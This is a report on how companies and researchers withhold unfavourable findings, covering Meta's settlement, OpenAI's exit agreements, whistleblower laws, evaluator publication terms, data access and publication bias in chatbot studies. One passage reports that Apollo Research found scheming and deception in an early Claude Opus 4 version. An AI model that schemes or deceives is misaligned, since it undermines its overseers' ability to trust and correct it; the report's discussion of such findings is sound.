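The states had accused Meta of hiding what it knew about the harm to children, but the settlement ended the trial before the jury could decide whether it had. Neither Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) nor Smalley's *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections, pay $17 billion* (2026) reports any admission of wrongdoing. The payment is weak evidence of what a jury would have found, because Meta had told the court that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, and a company might pay a great deal to avoid even a small chance of that.

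The settlement sets up an independent foundation to study social media, and Meta will give the foundation data from users who consent, IAPP reports. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years. The settlement also bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features.

The foundation could give outsiders data they have wanted for years. However, people who agree to share their data may differ from those who don't. For example, a teenager who uses Instagram until three in the morning might not want anyone to study that habit. The terms Smalley lists also don't require Meta to publish its own studies, so the company could start another study like Mercury and stop it again.

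### Disputes at Google and OpenAI

These cases have exposed Meta's research more thoroughly than any lawsuit has exposed a chatbot developer's. The public evidence about chatbot developers comes mostly from former employees.

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on AI ethics, wrote a paper with Emily Bender of the University of Washington and others on the risks of large language models. The paper, a review of existing research, warned about the energy the models use, the prejudices they absorb from their training text, and readers' tendency to mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions, including that they tell her who had objected, and offered to arrange a leaving date if they refused. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru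 says it fired her.

Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI division, published the company's reasons. He wrote that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, and had ignored newer work on reducing the models' energy use and bias. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, responded that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of the literature review. Dean's criticism of the paper may have been right, but authors can add missing references in an afternoon, and Google did not ask for a revision.

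"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" came out in March 2021 and became famous, partly because of the dispute over it at Google. A less famous case at Google is better evidence of how review can change a paper. In December 2020, Reuters reported that a senior manager had told researchers writing a paper on recommendation algorithms to "take great care to strike a positive tone", though the manager added that they should not hide from the real challenges. The draft described concerns that such systems promote disinformation and unfair results. The published version said they can promote accurate information and fairness. Researchers revise papers for many reasons, but this change resembles the one in the Philip Morris review of sudden infant death. In both cases, people found the change by comparing drafts.

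In December 2025, WIRED reported, citing four unnamed people, that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects. At least two members of its economic research team had left partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocating for OpenAI. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, then told staff that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them. OpenAI denied the allegation, and a spokesman said the team does rigorous work that also covers possible disruption.

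This case is weaker than the ones at Meta, because nobody has publicly identified a particular study that OpenAI withheld. Outsiders can't check whether the missing work was unfavourable, unfinished or poor. OpenAI had published unwelcome findings before. In 2023 its researchers and a co-author estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks done by about 80% of American workers. Cunningham complained that publishing such findings had become harder.

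Outsiders can learn even less about missing results from the departure of David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. Robinson had left by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. The person who writes a company's safety reports knows what was left out of them, so the criticism deserves attention. But a broken culture could mean rushed testing or bad management as easily as suppressed findings.

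### What individual cases can prove

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that something happens. The records from Meta also show how a company can suppress an unwelcome result. Staff run a pilot, managers find a flaw in it after seeing the results, and the full study never takes place. Or a lawyer advises a researcher to remove a passage, and the report goes to executives without it. People who want to prevent suppression need to know these steps, because a rule requiring companies to publish finished studies, for example, would not have covered Mercury.

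Like the tobacco archive, these records cannot show how often suppression happens, because lawyers chose them for their value in court. Sattizahn's testimony would sound much the same whether lawyers had interfered with five of the headset division's nearly 180 studies or with ninety. The former employees who come forward are also unrepresentative, since people who are content with how their company treats research rarely take its files to Congress. Others may have worse stories that non-disparagement agreements prevent them from telling.

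Comparisons between companies are just as risky. The school districts also sued TikTok, Snap and Google, and Insurance Journal noted that the allegations against these companies were less detailed than those against Meta. The other companies may have behaved better, or they may have done less research on their users. A company that never ran a deactivation study has no unfavorable results from one to hand over.

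### Do companies stop looking?

If internal studies become evidence in court, a company's lawyers may conclude that it should do fewer of them. An example with invented numbers shows when this makes financial sense. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that one of its features harms teenagers. Lawsuits over a real harm will cost $100 million if the company didn't know about it, and $400 million if an internal study had found it. A company that never studies the feature expects to pay 30% of $100 million, or $30 million.

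Suppose that an accurate study costs very little and that fixing the feature would prevent the lawsuits. If the fix costs $50 million, a company that runs the study expects to pay $15 million on average, so the study is worth doing. If the fix costs $150 million, the company expects to pay $45 million on average, and skipping the study is cheaper. Companies would therefore keep studying problems that are cheap to fix and avoid studying the features that earn them the most money.

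Some evidence from Meta fits this worry. Williams's third document describes lawyers trying to block or redesign studies because of litigation. According to the school districts' brief, Meta started a study of 4,000 American teenagers in 2023 only after senior leaders had resolved a "legal escalation" over it. One employee objected to a catchy acronym for the study because it would make the study sound more interesting if it leaked. Law360 reported that in August 2026 a senior data analyst at Meta told the Tennessee jury that the company should not publish its user research, because a famous leak had shown how others would misrepresent it.

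Yet Meta kept doing research after Haugen's leak. The same brief describes a 2022 survey of more than 1,000 mental health clinicians, the 2023 study of 4,000 teenagers, and another 2023 survey of 30,000 adults and 30,000 teenagers in 12 countries. The last two came after the lawsuits had begun, and the lawyers write that Meta never disclosed the results of either. The threat of lawsuits seems to have made Meta more secretive about its research without ending it, though nobody outside the company knows which studies it decided not to start.

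The verdicts and settlements of 2026 showed that companies have more to lose. A Los Angeles jury awarded one young woman only $6 million, Fortune (2026) reported, but New Mexico won a $942 million penalty, and the settlement with the states followed. It is too early to tell how other companies will respond. A lawyer at an AI developer could read these cases as a warning against studying lonely teenagers. But the states accused Meta of hiding what it knew as well as of causing harm, and it is much harder to accuse a company of hiding a bad result if it has published the result and warned its users.

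Secrecy also harms people outside the company. Parker Huston, a child psychologist who testified for Tennessee, told the jury that he could have treated his patients better if Meta had published some of its studies. The state had paid him about $40,000 for his work on the case, but his claim is plausible because doctors had few other sources of data on this scale.

Courts and legislators could change the calculation by holding companies liable for harms a reasonable company would have found, not only for those they knew about. In the example, if the lawsuits cost $400 million either way, skipping the study would cost an average of $120 million, and the study would be worth doing even with the expensive fix. But a court would then have to decide what a study nobody ran would have found.

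## Contracts and access rules that limit what can be published

When a company runs a study, the people who know the result have often signed a contract that stops them from revealing it. Outsiders face restrictions too, because they usually have to accept the company's terms to get its data or open an account. These terms show what a company could stop people from publishing, but not how often it did so.

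### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pays its employees partly in equity. In May 2024, Vox reported that people leaving the company could lose equity that had already vested unless they signed a release, and it published copies of the documents.

The contract that OpenAI (2024) drew up let employees who signed it keep their vested equity and gave them nothing else in return. Its nondisclosure clause covered OpenAI's data, trade secrets, policies, practices and "philosophies". An engineer who had signed it and knew of an unpublished study in which a chatbot made its users lonelier, for example, would have needed written consent from the company's chief operating officer to describe the study.

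The contract also had a non-disparagement clause, which barred "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The clause had no end date and no exception for true statements, so the engineer would have taken a risk even by citing an outsider's published study of the same harm.

Employees also had to keep the terms secret forever from everyone except their lawyers, financial advisers and close family. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal fees. With the terms secret, a journalist could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they had nothing to criticise or because they had signed, much as investors in Dye's model cannot tell whether a manager has no news or bad news.

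The contract allowed employees to give information to state and federal agencies, although they gave up any money an agency might win on their behalf. The engineer could therefore have reported the loneliness study to a regulator but could not have submitted it to a journal.

In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI gave people seven days to sign. When one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, the company warned that people who did not sign could not take part in its future share sales. Shares in a private company are hard to sell any other way, so OpenAI could have kept someone from cashing in their equity without formally taking it away.

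The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the day after Vox's first report. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then found his signature on company documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity, though the signature does not prove that he had read the relevant pages. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its rival Anthropic, later accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices.

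On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released people who had already signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Outsiders do not know how many people this exception covers, meaning those whom OpenAI had also promised not to criticise. Confidentiality duties also remained in place, so the engineer could now call the chatbot harmful but still could not reveal the study.

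Anthropic, like OpenAI, used such clauses. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included them, and said the company would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

Nobody has publicly linked a particular unpublished study to these agreements. OpenAI says it never cancelled any equity, but the threat of cancellation could have kept people quiet without being carried out.

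In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the company required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and barred them from whistleblower awards, according to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024). The exit contract expressly allowed such reports, so the first allegation may concern other agreements. Senator Chuck Grassley's letter to Altman also refers to employment and severance agreements. Grassley (2024) asked how many employees had requested permission to talk to federal authorities, and how often OpenAI had granted it. Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024) reported that the SEC would not say whether it had received a complaint.

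In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They called on AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They accepted that employees should use such a channel first, but wanted them to be free to go public until one existed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

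*On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts of how hard it is for employees to get approval to publish. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that approval had become harder to get, especially for a paper that described a problem without a solution. Another OpenAI researcher said the company published most of its research on the most serious risks. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind required a six-month wait before publishing "strategic" papers on generative AI. A lead researcher at Anthropic described staff there as "generally very free to publish things". These are the impressions of a handful of people. But if companies do prefer to publish papers that offer solutions, the findings they hold back will include many of the cases in which a safeguard failed.

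### Which findings can an employee report?

The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were legal. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. According to FindLaw's text of the law, a developer of the most powerful models may not use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting "a specific and substantial danger" that results from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report it to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. The law gives them no right to tell a journalist or publish a paper.

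The protection for reporting dangers covers only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and nobody yet knows how broadly courts will read that phrase. The danger must also meet the law's high threshold for catastrophic harm and arise in one of a few ways, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping control.

SB 53 is more useful when a company has misled the public. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee of a large developer can report a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, because making such a statement now breaks state law. An employee who knew that a system card omitted a disastrous test result could have grounds for a report if the omission made the card misleading.

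Employees who lose their jobs after raising a concern often cannot prove why. Sayidali and colleagues note that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company said the decision was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discrimination, which she denies. Under SB 53, if an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Employees can also sue for damages, which probably deters companies more than the state's fine of up to $10,000, since a large developer has revenue above $500 million a year.

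The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people than SB 53, including contractors, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It also overrides confidentiality agreements when a person reasonably believes that disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. Unlike SB 53, it sometimes protects people who go public, for instance if the authorities have failed to act on a report in time or the public is in imminent danger. But protection requires a breach of EU law, or at least conduct that defeats the law's purpose, so a troubling research result is not enough by itself.

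The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act had been in a Senate committee since May 2025 when Legisletter last updated its *S. 1792* summary in June 2026, and Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to act that August. The bill would protect workers who report breaches of federal law, security flaws, or failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and twice their lost pay.

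| Unpublished finding | California | European Union | US bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives expert help with a biological weapon | Safety staff can report it | Covered if the developer broke its duties under the AI Act | Probably covered |
| A developer's report misstates a catastrophic risk | Any employee can report it | Covered if the statement broke EU law | Covered if the statement broke federal law |
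| An AI scribe invents drug instructions | Covered only if the vendor broke a law | Covered only if the vendor broke a law, such as the rules on medical devices | Possibly covered, as a danger to health |
| A chatbot makes its users slightly lonelier | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

Much deployment safety research produces findings like the one in the last row. A null result about a safeguard would be even harder to report, because it may show no danger. Another American bill, introduced in October 2026, might help with some of these findings. It would protect people who report wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The agency pursues deceptive business practices, so an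 employee might be able to report that a company had advertised a chatbot as a cure for loneliness after its own study found the opposite.

### What evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators are not employees, and SB 53 does not protect them from retaliation. They also need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model or internal data. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant this access through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. Some of the paper's contributors work for evaluators, so they know these contracts well but also have an interest in better terms.

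Evaluators commonly show the developer a draft before publication. The effect on what gets published depends on what the developer may do with that draft. Suppose an evaluator finds serious errors in 9% of a chatbot's medical answers, while the developer's system card gave 1.7%. With a right to correct facts, the developer could point out that the evaluator had tested an old version of the chatbot. With a right to remove secrets, it could delete a description of how the chatbot's safety filter works. With a veto, it could block publication of the 9% figure.

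A company's right to remove secrets from a report can amount to a veto if the contract defines secrets broadly. OpenAI's exit contract treated any private information "created, discovered or developed" by the company as proprietary. If an evaluator's contract used similar wording for everything learned during testing, the evaluator's findings would themselves be secret. Under a better contract, results and conclusions would never be confidential, and the evaluator could tell readers when a deletion matters.

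The few publication terms that developers and evaluators have disclosed vary considerably. In its August 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required review and approval of the post, and that this was not true of its other published reports. For METR's 2026 work with Anthropic, the terms ranged from a right to redact private material to a right to veto a whole review. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it checks what its evaluators publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that their payment never depends on the result. Checking for confidentiality and accuracy is a narrower power than approval, but an evaluator that needs approval has to trust the company to withhold it only on those grounds.

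Developers sometimes publish outside evaluators' unfavourable conclusions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, included a warning from Apollo Research, a British evaluator. Apollo had found so much scheming and deception in an early version of the model that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic said that it had largely fixed the problem before the launch. A developer that had not fixed the problem might have been less willing to publish the warning.

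Evaluators also have to consider whether a developer will invite them to assess its next model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the choice with the members. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's report can comply with the contract and then invite a different evaluator next time. Over time, this could produce the kind of selection that Holman and Bruner simulated, even if no evaluator changes its conclusions.

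Evaluators can better resist limits on publication by acting together. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, published a standard that sets minimum conditions for their independence, access and transparency. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Under their proposal, a company would have a chance to correct factual errors but no influence over the conclusions. The public could receive a redacted report, while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full one.

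### Accounts, licences and data that researchers lose

Researchers who test a chatbot without the developer's cooperation have to accept its terms of service. These terms often forbid attempts to get around a product's safeguards, but researchers have to make such attempts to find out whether the safeguards work. A company can enforce the terms by closing an account. In late 2023 the artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would reproduce frames from well-known films, and the company banned him. He still published the results with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, but he had to open new accounts to finish the work, and Midjourney banned those too.

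Some software licences explicitly ban the publication of test results. Programmers call this kind of term a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. Oracle responded by forbidding customers to publish benchmark results without its consent, and other vendors copied the idea. These bans are not always enforceable. In 2003 a New York court stopped the maker of McAfee antivirus software from using one, after the company cited it to demand that a magazine retract an unfavourable review.

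Medical software had a similar problem. In 2015 *Politico* obtained 11 contracts between American health systems and vendors of electronic records, and all but one contained terms that could keep large amounts of information about the software from the public. Federal rules adopted in 2020 now forbid vendors of certified health software from restricting what customers say about its usability, its security or their experience with it, so a doctor can share a screenshot of a dangerous error. The rules may not cover an AI scribe, because a separate vendor may sell it without certification.

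Studies of social media depend on bulk data, and companies have withdrawn much of what they used to offer. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed researchers and journalists which public posts were spreading. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, requires an application, and most commercial newsrooms do not qualify. X ended affordable academic access to its data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that X also told some researchers to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month. That fee comes to $504,000 a year, which is more than many research grants.

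Even ordinary data agreements can bias a study. Platforms typically require researchers to delete any post that the platform has removed, which protects people who regret a post and want it gone. But if a researcher collects 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful, and the platform later removes 60 of those, the researcher must delete the same 60. Only 40 of the remaining 940 posts are hateful, so the rate appears to be about 4% instead of 10%, although users may have seen all 100 hateful posts.

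An agreement can also rule out a question before anyone collects data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a project in which Meta gives four research teams data on teenagers' use of Instagram but doesn't let them ask which posts the teenagers saw. Meta's own research suggests that the posts matter. It found that material close to promoting eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Even with excellent work, the outside teams may find little harm because they cannot separate teenagers who watch football from those who watch diet videos.

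Researchers who collect data without a platform's permission risk a legal dispute. New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the project stop, and in August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts. It never sued, although Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that it did. Facebook said it was complying with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, but the agency publicly replied that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research. The volunteers' extension kept working, but the researchers lost access to Facebook's advertising archive and to CrowdTangle.

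In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had used automatically collected posts to argue that hate speech was increasing on the platform. X claimed that the group had broken its terms of service and cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising. In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed. A doctoral student without the group's money and lawyers might have withdrawn a paper after receiving the same complaint.

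### What confidentiality protects

The risks companies cite when they limit researchers' access to data are real. In 2014 an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, used a personality quiz to gather data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never taken the quiz, and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Platforms restricted access to their data after the scandal, and users had reason to welcome the restrictions.

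On security, the UK AI Security Institute cites an article in which its Canadian counterpart argues that evaluators should withhold hazardous details but be open about their aims and methods. Publishing a test's exact questions also means they can get into the training data of later models, which spoils the test.

Trade secrets are a harder case because knowledge about safety can itself be a trade secret. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a 2025 study in which Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in the driverless car industry. Interviewees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, which made companies reluctant to share crash data. A company that finds a better way to prevent crashes has a fair claim to profit from it, but a much weaker claim to profit from withholding the number of crashes, which its passengers and other road users need to know.

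### Safe harbours and Article 40

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI developers offer researchers two kinds of safe harbour. The legal kind is a promise not to sue people who test a product in good faith and report flaws responsibly. The technical kind is a promise not to close those people's accounts, and developers could rely on universities to vouch for them. More than 300 people signed a letter supporting the idea. The technical promise matters more for publication because developers rarely sue researchers but can quickly close their accounts.

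Companies have only partly adopted safe harbours, which are promises of legal protection for good-faith researchers. Several protect people who report security flaws, but often not those who report harms such as bias or bad medical advice. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find software flaws, published a standard promise to good-faith AI researchers that binds only the companies that adopt it. That month Brundage and colleagues said developers and lawmakers still needed to introduce safe harbours. They would protect only researchers who follow established good practice, so that nobody could excuse a real attack by calling it research.

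Permission to test a model does not always include permission to publish the results. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to anyone who could use a single method to get GPT-5 to answer ten dangerous questions about biology, but participants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and all findings. Those terms are sensible for research on biological weapons. If developers applied them to research on loneliness or medical errors, a safe harbour would lead to more testing without adding to the public evidence.

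The European Union has gone further by giving researchers a right to data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines that the EU has designated as very large, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users there. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for non-public data to study systemic risks, such as risks to elections and users' mental health. A national regulator decides on each application, so the company cannot pick researchers whose methods it likes. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and promise to make their results publicly available free of charge. A company can object that a request would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must suggest another way to provide the data.

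The EU's Digital Services Act also covers data that anyone can see on a platform. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because the platform's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting public posts automatically.

Article 40 does not cover an AI scribe, or a chatbot that the Commission has not designated. It also leaves the company to prepare the data, and outside researchers can find errors hard to spot. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe an earlier programme in which academics waited almost two years for Facebook data. The academics had written several papers before they learned that a large share of users was missing from the data.

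Still, the right could expose some of the research that companies now keep private. The detailed rules list the results of tests on new features among the data that researchers may request, and they require platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold. During the 2020 election project, by contrast, academics depended on Meta's staff to tell them what existed. A researcher could now ask a platform for the results of an experiment on teenagers in the EU, if the overview was detailed enough to show that the platform had run one.

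## Unpublished null results in independent AI safety research

Researchers who obtain platform data under Article 40 must promise to make their results public. Most academic and non-profit researchers make no such promise, and their results can go unpublished even when no company tries to suppress them. Suppose a doctoral student spends three months testing whether a warning makes people check a chatbot's medical advice. The warning makes no difference, the student moves on to another project without publishing the result, and two years later someone at another university tests the same warning.

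### Why researchers with nothing to sell leave results out

Academics need papers that journals and conferences will accept and colleagues will cite. In machine learning, a common way to get one is to beat the previous best score on a benchmark, and a method that falls short rarely becomes a paper. *Reproducibility* (2025) describes the publication of negative results as rare in AI. It attributes this to rejection, the time a write-up takes, the lack of citations, and funders who prefer positive outcomes. These reasons are plausible, but the articles it cites for them come from medicine.

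Non-profit groups have audiences that prefer some results to others. A charity that campaigns against companion chatbots will get more press coverage for a study showing that they harm teenagers than for one that finds no effect, and a foundation that paid for a new safeguard would rather hear that it works. Staff will naturally write up the projects people ask about, so null results can go unpublished without anyone suppressing them. However, a null result that contradicts a famous claim can also make news.

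A failed safeguard is also harder to write up than a successful one. To show that a filter for dangerous requests can work, researchers need only one version that does. If the filter fails, reviewers will ask whether the researchers chose poor settings, trained it on too little data or made a programming mistake, and ruling out these explanations takes more experiments. Even after this extra work, few people will cite the paper.

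### The fate of 221 experiments

The best measurement of this loss comes from social science. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, followed experiments run through TESS, an American programme that pays for survey experiments on representative samples of adults. TESS keeps a public archive of its studies, similar to the FDA's list of drug trials. The three searched for papers from the studies conducted between 2002 and 2012, and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they found none.

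| Result, as the researchers described it | Studies | Never written up | Written up but not published | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null (most or all hypotheses unsupported) | 48 | 65% | 15% | 21% |
| Mixed | 82 | 12% | 39% | 49% |
| Strong (most or all hypotheses supported) | 91 | 4% | 34% | 62% |

Strong results were three times as likely to be published as null ones, mostly because researchers were less likely to write up null results. Null results that were written up were published almost as often as strong ones (10 of 17, compared with 56 of 87). But 17 papers are too few to rule out bias by journals, especially since researchers may have written up only their most interesting null results.

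Franco and colleagues also classified emails from 26 researchers who had not written up a null result. Fifteen thought the result had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting themselves, and nine had prioritized other work. The remaining two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

In Scientific American's *Social Sciences Suffer from Severe Publication Bias*, Daniele Fanelli, who studies publication bias, said the study of experiments run through TESS (Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences) very likely underestimated the problem. TESS had checked in advance that every design had enough participants, and weaker studies are probably published even less often. Researchers had also competed hard for places in the program, which gave them a reason to finish their projects. A safety researcher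 can test an idea on a chatbot in an afternoon and drop it the same day, so more results probably go unpublished in AI research.

### What is known about AI research

Nobody appears to have followed a known set of AI safety studies in this way, or to have surveyed safety researchers about what they left unpublished. The nearest evidence comes from another part of machine learning. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) describes McGreivy and Hakim's review of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluid flow. Of these, 93% claimed to beat conventional methods, but 79% of those claims relied on comparisons with a weak baseline. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish results in which machine learning does worse. Safety researchers also compare new safeguards with older ones, so they could also choose weak baselines or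 leave unfavorable results unpublished, but a review of fluid dynamics research can't show how often they do.

In *Dead Science Walking*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Chauhan (2026) tries to measure the problem with a "null result gap", the share of published hypotheses presented as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, Chauhan assumes that 92% of published hypotheses appear successful. About 36% of 100 studies held up in a large replication project in the field, so the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan also gives rough estimates of 0.60 for drug discovery, where one team reproduced 11 of 53 landmark studies, and 0.35 for cancer biology, but does not show the calculation for either.

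Chauhan chose these fields, none of which is AI, because their replication records are unusually well documented, and does not claim that they represent all of science. Missing studies are also not the only cause of the gap. A field that published everything would still have a large gap if its researchers often mistook chance for an effect. Calculating the gap for research on deployed AI would require repeating a sample of studies, but developers may have withdrawn the models originally tested.

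Chauhan worries most about AI systems that read the literature and propose experiments, because they could take its optimistic results at face value. Chauhan estimates that such systems could amplify the distortion by a factor of 2.18, but this figure is the product of three assumed multipliers (1.4, 1.3 and 1.2), and nobody has measured it in a working system.

### Chatbots, loneliness and persuasion

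Reviewers now have enough studies of how chatbots affect people to combine them and test for publication bias. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pools randomised trials on problems such as depression and anxiety. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* covers adolescents and young adults, and includes older, scripted chatbots. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) combines studies of chatbots, voice assistants and robots for loneliness in older people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) compares AI with human persuaders.

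The table gives effects in standard deviations, as in the earlier loneliness example. I² is the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain.

| Review | Comparison | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) | Variation between results | Publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Generative chatbots and control groups, 14 trials | 0.30 better (0.004 to 0.59) | Effect in a new setting could be anywhere from −0.85 to 1.67 | Selection model found bias |
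| *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* | Chatbots and control groups, 17 comparisons on depression | 0.43 better (0.23 to 0.62) | I² = 81% | Egger's test significant (p = 0.02) |
| Satake and colleagues | Loneliness before and after, 10 studies | 0.35 better (0.18 to 0.52) | I² = 47% | Egger's test not significant |
| Hölbling and colleagues | AI and human persuaders, 12 results from 7 papers | AI 0.02 more persuasive (−0.05 to 0.09) | I² = 76% | Egger's test significant (p = 0.018) |

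Both reviews with a significant Egger's test played down the result because a second method, trim-and-fill, added no missing studies. (Trim-and-fill adds hypothetical studies to balance results that have no counterpart on the other side of the funnel plot.) *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) treated significant tests on two of its three outcomes in much the same way. But trim-and-fill is unreliable when true effects vary widely between studies, as they seem to in the reviews of depression and persuasion. The lopsided plots may have a cause other than publication bias, but trim-and-fill can't establish that.

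Zhang and colleagues instead used a selection model and report that results showing a significant benefit were about 3.5 times as likely to appear as others. Correcting for this preference would normally lower the estimated benefit, but in their model the correction raised it from 0.41 to 0.54. They may have misread the direction of the bias, or the model may be unstable because it treats 44 overlapping results from 14 trials as independent. In either case, the model is a poor guide to how much evidence is missing.

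Satake and colleagues found no sign of publication bias, but they had excluded unpublished work, and Egger's test can easily miss bias with only ten studies. The lack of a control group in the pooled results is a bigger problem, because people who join a study when they are especially lonely often feel better later anyway. The only study in the review that used a large language model lacked the figures needed for the calculation, so the pooled estimate includes no chatbots of that kind.

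Randomised trials would be more convincing, but there are few. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three, with 190 people in total. The combined estimate was a reduction in loneliness, but the confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 standard deviations to an increase of 1.23. On the questionnaire from the loneliness example, that is a range from 26 points less lonely to 12 points more lonely.

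Wei, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose LLM Chatbots as Informal Step-0 Support*, examined whether chatbots affect people's connections with each other. Experiments with a total of 174 participants showed a very large improvement of 1.29 standard deviations, while surveys of 3,325 people showed no clear link. A structured exercise with a chatbot may help more than everyday use does, but an effect this large could also arise if small studies with unremarkable results had gone unpublished.

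The persuasion review found AI and humans about equally persuasive, which does not mean that AI fails to persuade. Hölbling and colleagues had to drop four papers because they could not get the statistics they needed, leaving only seven. Their search ended in May 2025, and some of the studies used models as old as GPT-3. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) has since reported sizeable effects on political behaviour, which earlier studies had hardly measured.

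### Harms that trials seldom measure

Most outcomes in the mental health reviews are symptoms that researchers hoped a chatbot would relieve. The 44 results that Zhang and colleagues pooled cover anxiety, depression, low mood, stress and, in one case, loneliness. A trial that measures only outcomes like these can show that users became more anxious, but not that they came to depend on the chatbot or received dangerous advice.

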